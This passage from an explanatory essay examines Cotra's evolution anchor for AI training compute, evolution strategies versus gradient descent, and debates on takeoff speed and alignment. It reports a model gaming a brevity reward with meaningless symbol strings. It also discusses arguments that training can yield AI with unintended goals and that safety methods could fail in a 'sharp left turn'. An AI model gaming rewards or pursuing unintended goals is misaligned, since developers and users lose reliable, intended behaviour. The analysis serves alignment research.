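One of her reasons was that evolution was wasteful in ways that engineers could avoid. A population's size depends on how many animals its surroundings can feed, and she thought populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Fitness was also a noisy signal of intelligence, since an animal's survival often depends on other things. Engineers could design tests that measure the abilities they want much more directly.

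Another reason came from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If animal brains together perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, the rate Cotra used for this comparison, evolution used that much computation in about a thirtieth of a second. If machine training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish.

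This is good evidence that engineers can obtain some abilities with far less computation than evolution used, but weaker evidence about general intelligence. AlphaStar only plays StarCraft II, and it began by imitating recorded games between people, whose brains had already taken evolution a great deal of computation to produce.

Cotra's remaining reason was the size of the number. In 2020, 10^41 FLOP was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford. Most experts who were pessimistic about machine learning had never considered a training run that large, so she doubted they could be confident it would fail.

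### Why the median stayed at 10^41

If Cotra thought engineers could beat evolution, it seems odd that she centred the evolution hypothesis on evolution's total computation. She had centred the lifetime hypothesis about three orders of magnitude above its biological figure, and she acknowledged that one could argue for moving the evolution hypothesis down.

She gave several reasons for leaving it unchanged. She wanted to keep the report simple and had spent the least time on this hypothesis. Her total might be too low because it leaves out whatever came before true neurons and because simulating the DNA of very simple animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Some machine-learning researchers would also say that AI needs more computation than evolution used.

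The network hypothesis with a median of 10^38 assumes that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, will work. The evolution hypothesis is for people who doubt this and expect to need a less efficient method. One reason not to lower the evolution estimate by several orders of magnitude is that it would then have fallen below the network estimate, even though it assumes a less efficient method.

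Cotra described leaving the median in place as "an easy fudge" to make up for the computation she might have missed. In effect, she set f / g to about 1, hoping that any unmeasured savings would roughly cancel the computation she had left out. She did let the probabilities tail off slowly towards smaller amounts of computation, but the median is not an estimate of how much an intelligently designed version of evolution would take.

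### The environment that evolution got for free

Both estimates include brains but not their environment. Brains evolve because they help animals deal with food, weather, predators and other members of their species, so a computer that repeated the process would have to simulate some of this too. Shulman and Bostrom noted that if the simulation had to be accurate down to the smallest physical details, it would require a completely infeasible amount of computation.

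They thought so much realism was probably unnecessary. Nature is probably not the best place to evolve intelligence, and an artificial environment could select for abstract reasoning over fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. A good test might take less computation than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life, in which case the estimates would be too high.

The objection does show that 10^41 is not a strict upper bound. Someone who insisted on copying evolution faithfully would have to simulate the environment as well, and Cotra assumed access to suitable data and environments when she gave her 90% estimate. Simulating the environment would only double the total if it took as much computation as the brains, but it would add six orders of magnitude if it took a million times as much. Nobody can rule out the higher figure for every ability, but a skeptic needs to name an ability that requires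 such a detailed environment.

### A bound too high to be useful?

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method in 2021. Scott Alexander describes the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of how the forecast has done. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant, much as the invention of the aeroplane changed what engineers could build between 1900 and 1920. He also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first.

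This is consistent with what he wrote in 2007. If selection works very differently from an engineer and much less well, the computation it used is a poor guide to how much an engineer needs. His objection is a reason not to use 10^41 as an estimate, but it barely weakens the case for using it as an upper bound, since a better method would only need less computation.

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. If it continues for long enough, people will eventually be able to afford any amount of computation, even enough to replay 500 million years of evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date from this one.

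Nostalgebraist has a point about the evolution anchor in particular. Knowing that 10^41 FLOP would probably be enough doesn't help anyone plan a training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computation used in AI, estimates that xAI spent $490 million training its model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that price, 10^41 FLOP would cost about 10^23 dollars, nearly a billion times what the world economy produces in a year.

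The bound is more useful for limiting the pessimistic end of a forecast. Cotra assumed that if transformative AI required more computation than the evolution hypothesis estimates, nobody would build it this century. Because she was confident in the bound, she gave that case only a 10% probability, but the bound had little influence on her central date. Astral Codex Ten points out that dropping every anchor except the one for a brain-sized network with feedback within hours or days barely changes the model's results.

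### The record to 2026

Grok 4 is still the largest publicly known training run, according to Epoch AI. Cotra's evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, is 2 × 10^14 times larger. At the 10^25 FLOP/s behind her estimate, evolution performed as much computation as Grok 4's training run every 50 seconds. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, as they have since 2020, they would reach the anchor in about 20 years, but the cost makes such growth implausible.

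The figure for Grok 4 is uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague, and other companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, announced on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. In a discussion of the announcement in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even a run ten times the size of Grok 4's would leave a gap of 13 orders of magnitude.

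None of this could have refuted the bound, which would fail only if someone used 10^41 FLOP and still did not get transformative AI. But machines have become so capable with so little computation that the true requirement now looks much more likely to be far below 10^41 FLOP than near it.

Cotra's overall forecast put transformative AI around the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten now considers about twenty years too late. The error came from the growth rate of effective computation, not from the evolution anchor. Cotra expected effective computation, the amount available multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

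Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets researchers get the same result with less computation. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers could not yet work on that goal directly. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like that image test. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had researched least.

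Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model moved the median date to 2043. John Crox checked this revision, which gives 2030 when Epoch AI's measured growth rates replace the original assumptions.

Faster algorithmic progress also changes the comparison with evolution, because Cotra's requirements assume 2020 algorithms. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, five years after her report. If methods became three times as efficient each year, its 5 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to roughly 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the median of Cotra's lifetime hypothesis, about 80 times below the median of the neural-network hypothesis that requires the least computation, and still nearly 12 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

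## How natural selection compares with machine training

Machine training has produced capable systems with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used. One likely reason is that training gets much more information from each trial.

### A direction for every parameter

A neural network contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Gradient descent runs the network on some examples and measures its error. Backpropagation then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The result is the gradient, which gives a direction for every parameter, and training changes all of them at once. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation,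 so getting the whole gradient takes only about three times as much computation as running the network once.

Natural selection gets far less information from each trial than machine training does. An organism may differ from its rivals at thousands of places in its genome, but the only feedback is how many offspring it leaves, and nothing shows which differences mattered.

Evolution strategies are training methods that rely on similar feedback. They make n copies of a model, randomly change all d parameters of each copy, and score the copies. They then move the original model's parameters towards the changes that scored high and away from those that scored low. The cosine of the angle between this move and the gradient measures how good the move is. It is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

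Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove a result that gives the typical cosine. If the slope is constant near the model, the estimate from n random directions is correct on average, but its mean squared error is (d + 1)/n times the squared length of the gradient. Take a gradient of length 1. The estimate then has an average squared length of 1 + (d + 1)/n, of which only about 1 lies along the gradient. So

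squared cosine ≈ n / (n + d + 1).

With a million parameters and 100 random directions, the squared cosine is 100/1,000,101, or about 0.0001, so the cosine is about 0.01 and the angle is 89.4 degrees. A short step in the resulting direction achieves about 1% of what an equally long step along the gradient would. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take about 333,000 random directions. For a single direction, the formula gives a cosine of 0.001, close to the average of 0.0008 that follows from a separate calculation in *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024).

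This comparison assumes that a gradient is available, but it often isn't in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions. A game score may not change smoothly with the parameters, so the usual methods also have to try random actions and estimate a gradient from the results. Gradient methods should therefore have a smaller advantage there.

### Evolution strategies in practice

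In 2017, Salimans and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with gradient-based methods. Across 51 Atari games, the evolution strategy beat the gradient-based method A3C on 23 and lost on 28. It used about three times as many frames of play but roughly the same computation, because it skipped backpropagation. On simulated robots, it needed up to eight times as much experience as a gradient-based method for the harder walking tasks, but less for some easy ones. It was also easy to split between machines. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one 18-core computer and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

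The gap was much smaller than one might expect from the formula. Salimans and colleagues argued that the number of parameters matters less than the intrinsic dimension of the problem, roughly the number of independent things that training has to get right. For example, duplicating every input to a simple model doubles its parameters without making the problem harder.

In a more extreme test, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters using a population of only 30. Fine-tuning is further training for a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Qiu and colleagues put earlier populations at 10,000 or more, although Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give 1,440 as the largest in the 2017 work. Qiu and colleagues' main task was Countdown, in which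 the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, later used a population of 30 on four tasks. Both teams compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models, and Qiu and colleagues also tried an older method, PPO.

| Experiment | Model and task | Before (%) | Evolution strategy (%) | Best reinforcement learning result (%) |
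|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.4 | 0.5 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 31.2 | 66.8 | 55.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 8.1 | 61.2 | 51.3 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, Countdown | 20.5 | 78.6 | 74.5 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 61.8 | 74.0 | 68.8 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, chemistry | 63.4 | 76.5 | 74.9 |
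| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, reading comprehension | 83.7 | 88.1 | 86.6 |

Qiu and colleagues allowed each method the same number of attempts at training questions, and the evolution strategy usually matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth of them. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, the evolution strategy used 1.8 million answers (300 steps with 30 copies and 200 questions), while GRPO used 32,000 (20 passes through the same questions with eight answers each). Their experiment shows that an evolution strategy can reach high accuracy, but not that it does so efficiently.

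### Why 30 copies can be enough

The formula gives a cosine of about 0.00007 for 30 random directions in a model with 7 billion parameters. *Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from this kind of geometry that evolution strategies applied directly to large language models are ineffective and unstable. The scores above show that they can work, so factors besides the geometry must matter.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that each step moves such a model about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful movement. This does little harm if performance hardly changes in the irrelevant directions. In their model, one step brings

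expected gain ≈ progress along the gradient − α²C / 2n,

where α is the step size and C is the total curvature, which measures how sharply performance falls away, added up over all directions. The first term doesn't depend on the size of the population. If most directions are nearly flat, C can be small even with billions of parameters, and a modest n makes the penalty negligible. When Dailey and colleagues varied the population in a Sudoku task, the gain per step stopped growing at about 30.

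There is independent evidence that fine-tuning involves few important directions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of randomly chosen combinations of parameters often worked nearly as well as adjusting all of them. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a model that learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters. Even 30 copies may be more than necessary, since *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) reports improvements with two. It traces earlier failures with small populations largely to the way the programs rescaled scores.

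All these models had already been pretrained on text, normally with gradient descent. Without pretraining, small populations do much worse. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with populations from 2 to 1,048,576 and found that large populations were necessary. Their best result was slightly better than a gradient-descent model's, but the two models had different designs, so this wasn't a direct comparison of training methods.

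Evolution strategies can also learn from random changes that are all harmful, which natural selection cannot do. Dailey and colleagues found that, partway through training, all 30 altered copies were worse than the original, but the original kept improving. The changes were nearly equal in size and did similar damage, so the remaining differences in score still showed which directions were better. If every mutant in a species is worse than the existing form, selection removes the mutants and leaves the species unchanged. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best copy at each step, which is closer to selection, the model improved more slowly.

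These experiments make it hard to give a single value for g, the engineers' advantage in the formula E × f / g. Gradients should help enormously when a task depends on millions of parameters in different ways, but they help much less when the reward isn't smooth or when earlier training has left only a few directions that matter. Natural selection is also held back by the slow spread of genes through a population, which none of these experiments includes.

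Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps the best of many candidate programs, but a language model proposes the changes, using what it has learned about code. So although AlphaEvolve is sometimes cited as a success for evolution, its results don't show that blind search works well.

### From apes to humans

The first of three inferences from evolution's inefficiency is that AI could improve in large, fast jumps. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed to the short step from apes to humans. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have the same general layout, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Selection works slowly and had only a few million years to produce this difference, so Yudkowsky argued that it can't have made very many complex changes, and that a few changes to a mind's design must be able to bring very large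 gains. He expected that AI could make similar jumps, and faster, with programmers in place of selection.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that chimpanzees are bad at technology because they were hardly selected for it. Their survival depends on finding food and getting along with each other. A process can improve steadily at what it optimizes while other abilities change abruptly. AI developers optimize for usefulness, so they should find and exploit partly useful designs along the way, which would make progress smoother.

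Christiano responded to the possible objection that selection was always optimizing for fitness, and that humans' takeover of the planet is fitness on a grand scale. He argued that selection can't favor a trait now because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from knowledge that benefits the whole group. A chimpanzee slightly better at teaching might have started its descendants toward civilization, but it would have had few extra offspring.

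Christiano's reply uses claim (b), that most selection was for things other than intelligence. The same claim makes AI look cheaper to build, so it favours both an earlier and a smoother arrival. How far the reply applies to current systems depends on what their training rewards. Fine-tuning often rewards success at a useful task directly. Pretraining rewards predicting text, and a useful ability could appear quite suddenly while prediction improves steadily. The step from apes to humans also remains evidence that small changes to an existing design can produce large gains. Developers would get those gains gradually only if they were already exploring the right changes.

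### Culture and the sharp left turn

A related worry is that an AI's abilities could rise suddenly during training and the methods that had kept it safe could stop working. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called this the "sharp left turn" in 2022. People who share the worry usually cite human history as a precedent. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, disputed the precedent in his 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

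He distinguished two learning processes. Selection slowly changes the genes that build a brain, while the brain learns much faster, throughout life. Almost nothing that an animal learns enters its genes, so for most of evolutionary history each generation had to start again. Language and teaching let people build on what others had discovered, and knowledge accumulated over thousands of years without much change in the brain.

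Pope argued that AI training doesn't have the same bottleneck. Gradient descent changes the model directly and keeps what it has learned from one step to the next. A language model also starts with a vast written record of human culture. AI has therefore already had the large gain that humans got from culture, and Pope saw no reason to expect a second one of the same kind.

Critics replied that AI may have a different bottleneck. Mathematicians can spend a month in a room with pens and paper and learn more mathematics without any new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, reached superhuman strength within days by playing against itself. In 2023, language models had no comparable way to keep improving through their own work, and a method that gave them one might produce a jump in capabilities. In a 2025 review of the dispute, Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued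 that this kind of open-ended learning could still bring a sharp left turn.

Defenders of gradual progress expect such methods to start out inefficient and improve, like other machine learning methods. GRPO is already a limited version, since it trains a model on its own attempts. This works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one, as in mathematics and games. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far such learning can extend beyond those fields.

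A second reply is that learners gain more from culture when they understand it better, as an expert gains much more than a child from reading the same library. If models cross some threshold of understanding, the text they have already read could suddenly become far more valuable to them. The evidence for such a threshold is weak, though, because people of ordinary ability can use scientific methods once they have learned them.

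Pope himself thought fast progress was possible if AI systems began to do AI research or seek out their own training data. His argument explains the human jump well enough that the jump alone no longer supports predicting a similar one in AI, but it doesn't rule out that AI still has bottlenecks to remove.

### Does the failure of a crude optimizer count as evidence?

The third inference concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but few people try to maximize their number of descendants. Many use contraception or drink diet soda, satisfying desires that once led to children and calories. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this that training an AI for one result can produce a mind that wants something else, and that it is hard to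 predict what.

Selection's failure to make humans pursue genetic fitness may be weak evidence about what a better optimizer would do, for at least three reasons. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection had no existing idea to turn into a goal, whereas a language model is trained on text about the goals its developers want it to have. Selection also affects behaviour only indirectly, through genes that build a brain, while gradient descent adjusts the network itself. Finally, selection is slow. It may not have caught up with the contraceptive pill, which has existed for only two or three generations, because a new gene with a 3% advantage needs hundreds of generations to spread.

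The argument from slowness is weaker than it looks. Selection continues after the environment changes, while developers often stop training a model before they release it, so the model may face new situations without correction. Faster search also doesn't help when two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Both goals get the same score, which gives an efficient optimizer no more basis than a crude one for selecting the intended goal. Unlike selection, developers can try to separate the two by designing more varied tests, but they have to think of the right ones.

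The fine-tuning experiments are a small, direct test of whether a more efficient optimizer is safer. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for giving short answers. When there was little or no penalty for departing from its original behaviour, the model trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which scored well but were useless. The model trained with the evolution strategy didn't do this, even with no penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the evolution strategy favours solutions that still work after random changes to the parameters, and that a trick like this would stop working after such changes.

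Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in sequence and found that the cruder method, an evolution strategy, moved the model's parameters about 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO did. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. The choice of optimizer can therefore affect what else a model learns or loses, but greater efficiency doesn't consistently bring the result closer to what the developers wanted. Neither experiment tested whether a model had acquired goals of its own.

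In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes raised a different objection, about which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. He expected people to design the learning algorithm themselves, as they designed aeroplanes. He rejected the view that an automated search would do most of the design work and produce a generally intelligent system that its makers don't understand. Such a search, he argued, works best when candidates take little computation to test and are too complicated to design by hand. Learning algorithms take a lot of computation to run, and their principles are fairly simple.

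Byrnes therefore preferred to compare evolution with engineers, the genome with the code they write, and a human lifetime with a training run. Modern language models fit this comparison only partly. People wrote their training algorithms, but gradient descent produced most of what happens inside the trained networks, and developers still struggle to understand the result. Byrnes made an exception for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, because its ability to learn within a single text came from an automated search, but he doubted that this sort of learning would be enough for general intelligence.

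Byrnes rejected the analogy but still expected very difficult alignment problems, whether engineers or an automated search designed the learning algorithm. He wrote that he had no idea which route would be safer.
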